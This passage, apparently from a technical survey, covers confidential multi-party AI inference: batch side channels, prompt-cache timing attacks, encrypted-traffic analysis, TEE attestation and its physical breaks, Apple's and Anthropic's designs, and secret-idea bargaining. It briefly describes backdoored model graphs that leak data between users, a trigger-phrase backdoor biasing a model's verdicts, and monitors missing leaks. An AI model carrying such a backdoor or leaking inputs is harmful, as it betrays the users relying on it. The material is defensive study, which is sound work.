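Even with separate scales, an answer can change with the number of other users. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With three significant digits, a computer that adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101.

A GPU splits long sums into parts, and serving software chooses the split partly based on batch size. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the serving program SGLang answered 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a math benchmark, under different loads. Changing only the load changed 33 answers. A cached prompt can also change how the software groups the sums, so an earlier user's request could affect the last digits of a later calculation.

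This channel probably reveals little about what Bob wrote, since the software bases its choice on quantities such as the number of tokens in the batch. The greater problem is that it makes disputes harder to settle. If the parties rerun the model to check a disputed verdict, a different load on the machine could change the answer, and they couldn't tell whether rounding or tampering had caused the difference.

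*CoRun* (2026) defines a GPU kernel as batch-invariant if a request gets the same output regardless of its position in the batch and of the other requests there. SGLang and vLLM both have modes that use only batch-invariant kernels, but Xin and colleagues measured 1.6 to 6.3 times the usual time per output token for SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times for vLLM's. The slowdown can also affect other customers. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a reproducible answer forced a batch of 11 onto the slower kernels, and the server's output per second fell by 56%.

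Newer methods slow the model much less. Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that answers change because the software switches kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the smallest set of values it must hold constant to stop the switching. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token. CoRun pads batches so that the model always receives a repeatable shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the shape of the batch. This made vLLM 5.4% to 6.9% slower, whereas vLLM's own batch-invariant kernels more than doubled the time.

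These methods correct only the rounding. Xin and colleagues assume that, mathematically, each answer depends only on its own request. A model violates that assumption if it caps how many tokens each expert can process or uses one scale for the whole batch, and its answers can then depend on other requests even with batch-invariant kernels.

### Proving that a model keeps users apart

Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, showed that a tampered model graph can break isolation between users in the same batch. The graph is the part of a model file that lists its operations and the arrays of numbers that pass between them. To detect such problems before deployment, they built the Batch Isolation Checker, which traces information flows through the graph:

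1. The operator fixes the size of every input, and the software works out the size of every array in the graph.
2. The operator specifies which parts of the inputs and outputs belong to which user.
3. The checker gives each user's input a numbered label. The weights are the same for everyone, so they get a neutral label.
4. The checker goes through the graph one operation at a time. For each array, it keeps a second array of the same shape that records whose data could have influenced each number. Taking the sine of a number leaves its label unchanged, and adding two numbers merges their labels. Each entry in a matrix product gets the merged labels of all the numbers that went into it. If an operation only rearranges an array, the checker rearranges the labels in the same way.
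5. The checker compares the labels on the outputs with the expected ones. If every number in each user's output carries only that user's label, the model is safe to batch. Otherwise, the checker flags it.

Storing every label for each number would take a lot of memory, so the checker stores only the smallest and largest. A number that depends only on user 3 has the pair (3, 3), and multiplying it by a weight doesn't change the pair. If the model then adds data from user 5, the pair becomes (3, 5), and two different labels indicate a leak. Merging can only lower the smallest label and raise the largest, so later operations can't hide the leak. The pair doesn't show whether user 4 also contributed, but any mixture fails the test.

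The checker also marks random numbers. For example, if a random number determines which row the model copies, the checker has to allow for every value the number could take. If the number is fixed, the checker can work out exactly which row the model copies.

A proof is possible because model graphs have much simpler control flow than ordinary programs. The task is also simpler than tracking labels through an AI agent, since no output should depend on more than one user. For the same reason, the checker has to treat Alice and Bob, who share a context, as one user. It can only show that nothing passes between them and Carol.

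Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from a public collection on Hugging Face. It proved 361 safe and found leaks in 269. The leaks were unintentional, and all came from dynamic quantization with a scale computed over the whole batch. Küchler and colleagues think they may be difficult to exploit. The checker reached neither conclusion for the remaining 1,050 files. It accepts only models in the ONNX file format, can't handle arrays whose size depends on the data, and needs a label rule for every operation in the graph. Each analysis took less than 30 minutes, and operators need to run it only once per model version.

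The proof applies only to the input sizes chosen in step 1, so the operator has to repeat it for every size the server will use. It also relies on several assumptions about the rest of the system:

- The server assembles batches and returns results correctly.
- The compiler translates the graph into GPU code without changing what it does.
- The graph keeps no state of its own, and the server doesn't mix up the KV caches it stores between tokens.
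- The sizes of inputs and outputs are not secret.

The checker doesn't cover timing. It is most useful for files that a third party has converted or modified, which Küchler and colleagues consider the main risk. For an intermediary that runs only occasionally, the operator could also avoid sharing by giving each run its own batch. That wastes most of the GPU's capacity, but only for the few minutes the run lasts.

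### Response times and shared prompt caches

Running each request in its own batch doesn't prevent leaks if users share a prompt cache, because the first token arrives sooner when the beginning of a request is already cached. With only an ordinary account, Carol can guess how Bob's prompt begins, send her guess and time the first token. If it arrives quickly, someone has recently sent that text, and she can extend her guess a little at a time.

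Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 companies for prompt caching in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers collected 250 response times for these matching prompts and compared them with 250 for completely new prompts. They found that eight companies cached prompts, and seven of these shared at least one cache among all their customers. At least five companies made changes after the researchers reported the problem.

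Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, measured how much three published attacks could recover from a server without defenses:

- An attack that looks for one hidden token among 467 candidates succeeded 92.4% of the time on a model with 14 billion weights. On a model with 1.8 billion weights, it succeeded only 6.2% of the time, because small models process text so quickly that a cache saves little time.
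- An attack that looks for a name and a condition among 250,000 combinations succeeded up to 59.4% of the time.
- An attack that observes the order in which the server answers a group of guesses succeeded 68% to 82% of the time.

Giving each customer a separate cache reduced all these rates to 1% or less. On the larger model, it also increased the median wait for the first token by about 45%. The added delay depends on how much customers' prompts overlap. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), 9% to 60% of requests in real datasets share a beginning with another request from the same user, and up to 30% share one with a different user's request. Separate caches prevent reuse only between different users.

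Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache but hides how fast it is. It counts the different continuations of each sensitive text, because an attacker has to try many and an ordinary user usually sends one. Mirage allows one continuation at full speed. After that, it delays the whole response so that it starts about as late as the slowest 3% of uncached responses. The GPU can serve other users during the delay. With Mirage, the attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Someone who requested a sensitive cached text waited 150 milliseconds normally and 418 milliseconds during an attack.

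Yan and Zhang also prove a lower limit on the number of guesses. If a secret contains H bits and each response reveals at most C bits, an attacker needs at least H/C guesses to recover it reliably. For a 20-bit secret, that is 20 guesses at one bit each, but 2,000 if the delay reduces the leak to 0.01 bits. The value of C comes from testing how accurately existing methods can distinguish delayed responses from uncached ones, so a better method could reduce the limit. The count of guesses also fades over time, so an attacker who waits 138 seconds after two quick guesses can make another at full speed. Yan and Zhang rely on the server having discarded the cached text by then.

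An intermediary doesn't need this machinery if it deletes the cache entries for private text, such as a business plan, after each run. Deleting them hardly slows the server down because nobody else is likely to submit the same text.

Parties who rent a hosted model also have to check how their requests reach it. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found that OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept the caches of different accounts separate when customers contacted them directly. When requests went through OpenRouter with its default settings, accounts shared caches at all three. OpenRouter used its own account with each provider, so the provider treated all of OpenRouter's customers as one. In the tests with two OpenRouter accounts, all of Groq's responses reported cached text, compared with 4.8% of OpenAI's. Customers who supplied their own provider keys had separate caches.

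*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found the problem on a larger scale. One OpenRouter account could detect another's cached prompts for 12 of 28 model listings, which together carried about a third of the eligible traffic. All five open-source relay programs tested had the same leak when customers shared a provider account. Many providers report how many input tokens came from the cache, so an attacker doesn't have to time the responses. On one commercial route, Sun and colleagues used the reported count to recover eight consecutive pieces of a secret they had planted, 16 bits in total.

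The relay can fix this by passing on a customer identifier that the provider uses to separate the caches. Sun and colleagues estimate that this would raise costs by only 1.7% to 2.5% if customers still shared the cache for the public beginning of their prompts, such as standard instructions.

### The size and timing of encrypted packets

Unlike caches, which leak information to other customers, network traffic leaks it to anyone who carries the traffic, such as an internet provider, a government or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi. Encryption hides a message's content but not its length or timing. Chat services usually stream answers, often one token per packet, so packet sizes can reveal each token's length. *From Models to Services* describes an attack that used these lengths to reconstruct 29% of the responses from commercial assistants and infer the topic of 55%.

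*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one topic. The two Microsoft researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions, then trained classifiers using only the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted packets. They scored each classifier on the share of target conversations it found and the share of its alarms that were correct, with 100% as a perfect score. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the models. The lowest score was 71%, for an Amazon model.

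McDonald and Bar Or also projected that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an observer could find 5% to 20% of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation. It is too optimistic for the observer, because 11,716 unrelated questions are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, and at that rate false alarms would outnumber correct detections. However, the attack improved with more training data, and an observer could watch the same person over many conversations.

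Speculative decoding adds another signal. To save time, a small model or a lookup table predicts the next several tokens, and the main model checks them all at once. The server sends several tokens together when the predictions are right and only one when they are wrong. The resulting pattern of large and small packets depends on the text, even if padding hides the length of each token.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used this pattern to work out which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. They identified the question 78% to 100% of the time when the model's answers varied little, depending on the type of speculative decoding, and 24% to 99.6% of the time when the answers varied more. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. An observer who trained on similar questions, without knowing the exact ones, could still identify the disease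 or symptom 20% to 40% of the time.

Both groups tested defenses. The Whisper Leak rows are for GPT-4o mini, one of the hardest models to protect.

| Defense | Attack | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each packet | Whisper Leak | Score fell from 97.5% to 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Sending five tokens at a time | Whisper Leak | Score fell from 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
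| Adding fake packets | Whisper Leak | Score fell from 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| Combining tokens from several steps | Speculative decoding | Accuracy fell by up to 50% | Text appears in bursts |
| Padding packets by random amounts | Speculative decoding | Accuracy fell by 70% | Up to 8.7 times as much data per packet |
| Padding all packets to one size | Speculative decoding | Accuracy fell by 98% | 230 times as much data per packet |

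For most other models, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk from Whisper Leak. OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or collected their data. Some other companies declined to act or never replied.

Partial defenses still let an observer learn a lot from traffic. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that rewording prompts only reduced an observer's accuracy at identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. It concludes that a defense has to change the whole pattern of traffic, because attacks combine packet sizes, timing and bursts. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) argues that systems that prioritize efficiency can't eliminate such leaks. Sending data at a constant rate can reduce them, but it more than doubles bandwidth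 use.

An intermediary can give up some efficiency because nobody needs to watch its answer appear word by word. It can wait until the answer is complete, then send it in a single message of fixed size. A 400-token answer has about 1,800 characters, so the system could send every answer, even a bare YES, as a two-kilobyte message. It also has to send the message at a fixed time that allows for the longest possible run, or the delay would reveal how long the run took. TME's padding of short answers serves a similar purpose. The parties should also pad the documents they submit, since the size of an upload shows roughly how long a business plan is.

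### Neighbors on a partitioned GPU

Cloud companies can divide one Nvidia GPU into partitions, each with its own memory and processors, and rent them to different customers. The partitions still share a power supply, a connection to the rest of the machine, and driver software. The previous section described how, despite the partitioning, Fu and colleagues estimated people's ages from the whole GPU's power use.

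Most of the related attacks they review identify only the model or type of program a neighbor is running. One reads power and temperature, and another reads the amount of data moving between the GPU and the rest of the machine. A third, GhostAccess, uses the CPU's cache and identifies programs with over 99% accuracy. These attacks do little harm to an intermediary, because the parties want everyone to know which model it runs.

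Two other attacks reveal more about the text itself. Behind Bars uses delays in memory operations to infer the length of a neighbor's text. With mixture-of-experts models, it can also distinguish between prompts of the same length. MoEcho infers characteristics of a prompt from the load on each expert, and reconstructs parts of the answer from the sequence of experts used.

Turning off telemetry (the readings that a GPU reports about itself), as Nvidia recommends for partitioned GPUs, stops the attacks that depend on those readings. The operator loses some monitoring data, but the model doesn't slow down. Turning off telemetry doesn't stop Behind Bars or GhostAccess, because those attackers measure the effects of sharing from their own programs. To keep such attackers off the GPU, the operator has to reserve all of it for the intermediary. To stop attacks through the main processor's cache,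 the operator has to reserve the whole machine.

The owner of a reserved machine may still be able to observe which parts of memory a program uses. *SparSEEty* (2026) shows that this can reveal the text when the software skips weights predicted to have little effect on the next token. The choice of weights depends on the text, and the attack used it to reconstruct tokens from both prompts and answers with high accuracy, even when the model ran inside a TEE. The operator can prevent this leak by turning off the optimization, so that the model reads the same weights for every token, but the model then runs more slowly.

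## Proving to the parties that the limits were in force

An operator can promise to reserve a machine for Alice and Bob, erase its memory after the run and turn off risky optimizations. Bob, whose business plan is still on his own computer in another city, can't see whether any of this happens. Attestation gives him evidence before he sends anything. Duddu and He write its basic form as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

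Hash(code) is a short fingerprint of the program. Changing one character of the program changes the fingerprint unpredictably, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different program with the same one. The nonce is a random number that Bob picks for this occasion. The exchange goes as follows:

1. Bob sends the nonce to the machine.
2. The hardware took the program's fingerprint when it loaded. It now signs the fingerprint and the nonce with a secret key that only the hardware can use.
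3. Bob checks the signature with the matching public key. A chain of certificates leads from that key to the chip's manufacturer, which vouches that the chip is genuine.
4. He checks that the nonce is his and that the fingerprint belongs to the program he and Alice agreed on.
5. If everything matches, he encrypts his plan so that only the attested program can decrypt it, and sends it.

Without the nonce, the operator could record a valid signature on Monday, install different software on Tuesday and send Bob the old signature.

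A large model usually runs on a GPU, so Bob needs evidence about both the GPU and the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the process for Blackwell, the generation after the H100. The main processor signs a measurement of the software, and the GPU signs a report about itself. The GPU releases the keys for exchanging data only after both are verified. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced the H100's signature to a unique key that Nvidia burns into each chip during manufacture.

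Step 5 is a weak point because Bob may verify one machine and send his data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual encryption for web traffic. An attacker could pass on evidence from a legitimate server while diverting the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected products include Private Processing, Meta's confidential computing service for WhatsApp.

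### Attesting a whole run

A fingerprint of the program doesn't show which inputs it received or what it answered. TME, Duddu and He's system, therefore signs a separate record for each stage:

- the weights of the main model, including the add-on from its safety training
- each party's input
- the answer, together with the prompt and the records for the weights and inputs
- the monitor's verdict on that answer
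- the paraphraser's rewrite, if there was one
- for a database search, the number of records the program went through

Later records contain hashes of earlier ones, so nobody can swap the model or an input without invalidating every later record. The private texts appear only as hashes. Bob can hash his own plan and check that the run used it. For a text he may not see, such as a secret prompt, he compares the hash in the record with one the text's owner published earlier.

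Duddu and He's claim that the hashes reveal nothing about the private texts is reasonable for a long business plan but wrong for a short input. If Bob's input is his fortune as a 32-bit number, anyone who sees its hash can find the fortune by hashing all 4.3 billion possible values, which takes a modern GPU seconds. Attaching a long random number to the input before hashing it prevents this. Duddu and He mention this precaution when they combine several parties' records, but not when they describe the input record.

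The software combines records because each hardware signature takes time. With four parties, it hashes each party's question and answer, combines the four hashes into two, and combines those two into one, which the hardware signs. If Bob is third of the four, he receives the fourth party's hash and the combined hash of the first two. He can then recompute the signed hash without learning what anyone else asked. Alternatively, the hardware can attest once to a signing key created inside the TEE, and the software can sign with that key from then on.

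Hashing the weights took about a minute, but the system does this only once, at startup. After that, hashing and signing added 0.02% to 0.18% to the running time with hardware signatures, and 0.001% to 0.014% with the key inside the TEE. The runs lasted seconds, but the overhead would be small even for a one-word answer, because hashing and signing with hardware signatures took only 6 to 11 milliseconds per party in the set task. In earlier benchmarks that Duddu and He cite, the slowdown from the TEE itself was below 7%.

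None of TME's records shows that Bob's plan was erased. Hardware can sign a statement about what a program computed, but it can't certify that no copy of the plan exists anywhere. Bob has to infer erasure from the code, so someone he trusts must read the program, check that the step that deletes the inputs works, and confirm that the program's fingerprint matches the one the hardware signed.

### What a valid signature leaves open

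The same reasoning applies to every other limit. Attestation identifies exactly which program is running, but it doesn't show whether that program enforces the limit. For example, a server that rounds all its users' numbers on one shared scale can produce a valid signature and still let Carol work out Bob's text.

The weights are harder to judge than the code. If someone trained the model to favor any business plan that contains a certain phrase, Bob can use the weights' fingerprint to confirm that exactly those weights ran, but not to detect the backdoor. The record of the monitor's verdict is similarly limited. It proves only that the monitor found no leak, and in TME's tests the monitor missed up to a quarter of leaks.

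A signature also can't show that the chip is sound, only that the signer had a key the manufacturer certified. An attacker who has extracted that key from a chip can produce signatures that look the same.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The largest attempt to make such evidence useful to ordinary people is Apple's. iPhones and Macs send requests that are too demanding for the device's own models to Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out five requirements:

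- Stateless computation: the servers use personal data only to answer the request and keep none of it afterward, including in logs.
- Enforceable guarantees: technical measures enforce the promises, which must not depend on outside components such as the machines that distribute traffic.
- No privileged runtime access: Apple's staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage.
- Non-targetability: an attacker can't go after one particular user without attacking the system broadly.
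- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers run the same version.

The servers discard data in three ways. The software deletes a request's data once it has sent the response. It also periodically recycles the areas of memory that handle user data, in case the deletion missed something. Each server also encrypts its data volume with a random key that it never stores and replaces at every restart, so anything written there becomes unreadable after a restart. The servers have no remote shell or general logging tool, and only predefined measurements can leave them.

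Of these measures, only deletion happens after every request. Data it misses could survive until the next recycling or restart, and a later request might in principle be exposed to it. That is a sensible compromise for a service with a constant stream of users, but an intermediary that compares two business plans a week could restart after each run.

To let outsiders check the software, Apple records the fingerprint of every version in a public log. Apple can add entries but can't remove them without detection. A user's device encrypts its request only to servers whose attested fingerprint is in the log. Apple therefore can't give one user's requests to a special version that keeps copies without making that version's fingerprint public.

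Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of the log entry or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. A bad version could therefore run for a while before anyone outside Apple could examine it. Because of the log, Apple couldn't later deny having run that version, which deters deliberate cheating more than it prevents mistakes.

Apple also assumes that someone will eventually break into a server physically. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server, checks them again at the data center, and issues a certificate to each machine that passes. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, and the system that assigns servers has no information identifying the user. Only a small subset of servers can read each request. An attacker who controls one server therefore gets a small, random share of the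 traffic and can't steer a chosen person's requests to that server.

PCC serves one user at a time and returns the answer to that user. It is therefore closer to the service in Lampson's confinement problem than to an intermediary, and it needs no limit on what the answer contains. It is good evidence that a company can run stateless models on a large scale, but it doesn't test how to return an answer to someone who must not see all the inputs.

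Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a commentary from the week of the announcement, praised the design but pointed out that the promise not to retain data depends on what Apple uses the servers for. Apple can keep the promise for inference, meaning running a finished model, but not in general for training, because a trained model encodes some of its training data in its weights. Apple's announcement mentioned only inference. A party to an intermediary could use a record like TME's to check that no training took place during a run, since a model whose weights have the same fingerprint before and after the run has learned nothing from it.

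Trail of Bits' other objection was that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple designs the chip, certifies it, writes the software and runs the data center, so the evidence comes from the company whose promises it is supposed to support. Independent inspection of the published software reduces the need to trust Apple but can't reveal a flaw in the chip.

### Moving the service to Google's data centers

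Apple announced on June 8, 2026, that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's new models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and the most demanding ones run on servers with Nvidia GPUs, Google's Titan security chip, and Intel processors that support TDX. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the same five requirements for this different hardware.

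The move partly answers the objection about the keys. For any component that could send user data out if it were compromised, attestation has to start from roots of trust (the chips or keys that the rest of the evidence depends on) from at least two independent manufacturers. Forging the evidence would then require breaking or corrupting two vendors. Apple also keeps a public, append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, so a genuine chip in an unknown location should not qualify.

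In addition to using a TEE, Apple requires that outsiders be able to inspect all the software on the machine, including the host's operating system, which a TEE is supposed to make irrelevant. A separate process handles incoming network data first, the shared software that runs the model restarts after a short time, and the attested keys are kept in their own virtual machine, away from outside inputs. Apple planned to phase in all the protections over a preview period in the summer of 2026, so the earliest users had fewer of them.

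Apple alone still approves the software. An iPhone owner may accept that, but Alice and Bob would each want the power to reject a version.

### Who holds the decryption keys

A design from Anthropic comes closer to giving them that power. In June 2025, Anthropic published a joint report with the security company Irregular on confidential inference, which means running a model so that its host can read neither the model nor the data. According to Irregular, the model's owner wants to keep the weights secret, the user wants to keep the data secret, and the cloud provider wants to assure both of them that it can't read the weights or the data.

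Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains the central part of the design. Most of the software that serves a model is large and changes often, so Anthropic treats it as untrusted and lets it handle only encrypted data. A small program called the loader does the rest:

1. A security chip measures each stage as the loader's machine starts up and reports a hash of the result.
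2. A separate keyserver checks the hash. It releases the decryption keys only if the loader is the approved version and its debugging features are off.
3. The loader decrypts the weights and the request, passes them to the AI chip, and encrypts the answer before returning it.

The loader runs only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, and several engineers must have reviewed them. If the loader works correctly, the data stays confidential whatever the rest of the system does. So the parties only have to examine the loader, a small program that rarely changes, instead of the whole serving stack.

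Anthropic called this early research and did not promise a product. In the design, another server, which turns the prompt into tokens, would also see the unencrypted text. Not all AI chips supported confidential computing, so Anthropic would still rely on its cloud providers for physical security and for the software that separates virtual machines.

In this design the keyserver determines what counts as trustworthy, whereas in Apple's design the user's device does. Anthropic suggests that outside parties could validate the loader and run independent keyservers. That would suit an intermediary well, because if Alice and Bob each ran a keyserver, each plan would stay encrypted until its owner's keyserver had checked the evidence. Bob's keyserver could also refuse further runs once his ledger showed that the limit on released bits had been reached.

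Apple's server certificates and hardware ledger have a similar benefit because they tie the evidence to particular inspected machines, which attested TLS fails to do in a service like Meta's. Google's system for counting topics in voice recordings depends less on evidence about the model, but like the others, it assumes that the TEE works.

### Physical attacks on memory

In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with modest equipment can undermine that assumption. The processor in a TEE encrypts data before writing it to the memory modules, which are separate parts that plug into the motherboard. An interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and a module, can observe or alter the traffic between them.

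Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) describes two such attacks, WireTap (Georgia Tech and Purdue) and Battering RAM (KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham). The equipment cost from about $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven reports that its researchers extracted sensitive information from protected servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros. Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory.

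*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended this attack to DDR5 memory, which current servers use, with a setup that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had estimated around $170,000. The attack exploits deterministic encryption, in which the same data in the same place always looks the same after encryption. An observer can therefore recognize repeated values without decrypting them, and can sometimes use them to work out a secret key. Intel's earlier design for personal computers had stronger protection but could cover only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up that protection to cover a terabyte.

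The researchers extracted an Intel attestation key from a machine whose status was fully up to date. They could then sign valid-looking evidence for software running with no TEE protection, and could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. The damage therefore extends beyond the machine under attack. Bob could complete every step of the check, see only valid signatures, and still send his plan to a machine that does not protect it.

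*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) disclosed a newer attack in September 2026. An interposer built from about $159 worth of parts silently drops some writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The encryption can't detect this because the old data decrypts correctly and contains nothing that shows its age. On Intel TDX, the researchers got a backdoored virtual machine to pass attestation as a trusted one, and in the default mode they could also read a victim's memory. The attacker needs only one brief visit to install the interposer and can do everything else in software.

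SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reports that both companies consider attacks that require physical access to be outside the scope of their products. Both companies repeated this position in response to DDRop, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said no microcode update can change the memory encryption in existing processors.

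The companies had stated this limit beforehand, and few people can physically reach a server in a well-guarded data center. But customers often choose a TEE because they don't want to trust whoever has the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and pressure from law enforcement as ways to get physical access. The clearest consequence for an intermediary is that neither Alice nor Bob should host the machine. A large cloud provider with no interest in their deal is a much better choice, although the parties then have to trust its guards and staff.

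Some attacks need no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious host read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation, and it worked every time. AMD acknowledged the vulnerability and issued firmware updates. *SKYFALL*, another attack on AMD processors, lets the host's software recover data from confidential virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache.

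Bob can refuse a machine whose evidence shows outdated firmware, which helps against flaws the manufacturer has already fixed. It doesn't help against TEE.fail, which worked on machines with current firmware. For that case, Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the machine is physically in a secure cloud facility, or accepting only particular processors from an approved list. Several blockchain projects that relied on TEEs are introducing such checks, and Apple's ledger of Google's machines serves much the same purpose.

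### Have the GPU limits gone away?

Shumailov and colleagues named two weaknesses of Nvidia's hardware in early 2025. The GPU did not encrypt its memory, and nothing guaranteed that it would reset between runs.

The H100 stores data unencrypted in the GPU's memory. The GPU blocks the rest of the machine from reading it, so an attacker would have to probe the memory directly. That memory is sealed in the same package as the GPU's processor. Gu and colleagues note that opening the package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and that Nvidia excludes such attacks from its threat model. The weakness is therefore less serious than it sounds. The cheap attacks so far have targeted the main processor's memory, which is encrypted but sits on removable modules.

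According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the direct link between H100s was unprotected, so when a model was too large for one GPU, the GPUs had to exchange data securely through the host. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the direct link.

Accounts differ on how Blackwell GPUs protect their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that the B100 encrypts it, although cloud providers did not yet offer a B100 in confidential mode to test. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* states that the links are encrypted but describes data in the GPU's memory only as "protected". Nvidia states in its release notes that one Blackwell card, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic to its external memory.

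It is also unclear whether any of these GPUs guarantees a reset between runs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the GPU starts only firmware signed by Nvidia and that nobody can modify the firmware until the next reset. This protects the firmware, but it doesn't clear Alice's plan from memory before Carol's run. The safest course is to have the attested software clear the GPU between runs, so that the parties can find that step in the code.

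Most of the components in Nvidia's system are closed, so outsiders can check only part of it, and Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct its design from patents and intercepted messages. Their slides for *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* report that the processor and GPU encrypt the content of certain control messages but not the bookkeeping data around them.

### Verifying a model whose weights are secret

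Alice and Bob may face the same difficulty with the model itself, because they can't fully verify a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. A company that spent heavily on training won't publish the weights, and keeping them secret can also serve safety. Irregular cites a RAND report that strongly recommends confidential computing to protect models with dangerous capabilities from theft.

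A fingerprint still helps when the weights are secret. If the owner publishes a hash of them, the parties can confirm that the same model judged both plans and wasn't swapped for one that favors Alice. They can also test the model beforehand and confirm that the real run uses the same one. If the model gave visibly biased answers in 1% of ordinary cases, testing it on 300 ordinary cases chosen at random would reveal at least one biased answer about 95% of the time.

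Tests like these won't find a backdoor that responds only to a phrase Alice knows. Publishing the weights would let Bob's experts examine the model's internals, but nobody can rule out a backdoor by reading billions of numbers. Alice could also use the published weights to rehearse her plan against the model.

For secret code, Shumailov and colleagues propose that a public model act as the auditor. Combined with records like TME's, the audit could work like this:

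1. A TEE loads the private code and the public auditing model.
2. The model reads the code and answers questions that the parties agreed on, such as whether the program ever writes a prompt to disk.
3. The hardware signs the YES or NO answers together with the code's fingerprint.
4. In the real run, the parties check that the program has the same fingerprint.

Step 4 prevents the owner from submitting clean code for the audit and running something else. The code stays secret, but its owner could plant misleading comments, as in the regulator's audit. Software can strip out comments, but variable names and text inside the program can mislead too. The auditor might also miss a bug. The method doesn't extend to weights, because a language model can't read them for meaning as it reads code.

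The parties can avoid much of the conflict by ensuring that confidentiality doesn't depend on the secret part, as Anthropic does with its loader. A small public program would decrypt the inputs, load the secret weights without letting anything change them, release only a permitted answer and erase everything else. Alice and Bob could read that program in full. Even a backdoored model could then leak only what the permitted answer can carry. Because the weights are secret, the parties would mainly be unsure whether the answer was right.

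## Selling ideas and bargaining through a model that forgets

Erasing the inputs after a run protects a secret its owner wants to keep, and it can also help an owner who wants to sell one. Suppose Alice has designed a better battery and Bob might buy the design. He won't pay until he has seen the design and judged what it is worth, but once he has seen it, he has no reason to pay.

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) called this a fundamental paradox in the demand for information. A buyer who can't inspect an idea may offer what such ideas have been worth on average. That is too little for the best ideas, so their owners don't sell. The average value of what's left for sale then falls, and buyers offer even less.

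The law offers only partial protection. Arrow pointed out that using information tends to reveal it, that employees spread it when they change firms, and that it is hard to define the boundary between similar ideas. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) would help Alice sue Bob only if she discovered that he had used her design and could prove it. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups which found that many deals with investors never happen, possibly because founders fear imitation.

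Bob could send an agent, a model that acts for him, to read Alice's design inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). If there is no deal, the system erases the agent's memory along with the design, whereas a human expert would still remember it. Bob gets nothing if he refuses to pay, so Alice can safely show his agent everything.

### The NDAI model

Stephenson and colleagues model this idea as a game between a seller and a buyer. The invention is worth ω if the buyer invests in it, where ω lies between 0 and 1 and only the seller knows it. Without the buyer, the seller can earn only a fraction α of that value.

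Without a TEE, the seller chooses how much of the invention to reveal, and the buyer then either pays or uses what he has seen without paying. Not paying is always more profitable for him. The seller foresees this and reveals nothing, so she earns αω and the buyer earns nothing.

With a TEE, the game goes as follows:

1. The seller learns the value of her invention.
2. Both parties decide whether to use the TEE. If either refuses, they are back in the first game.
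3. The buyer gives his agent a spending limit. The seller gives her agent all or part of the invention.
4. Inside the TEE, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
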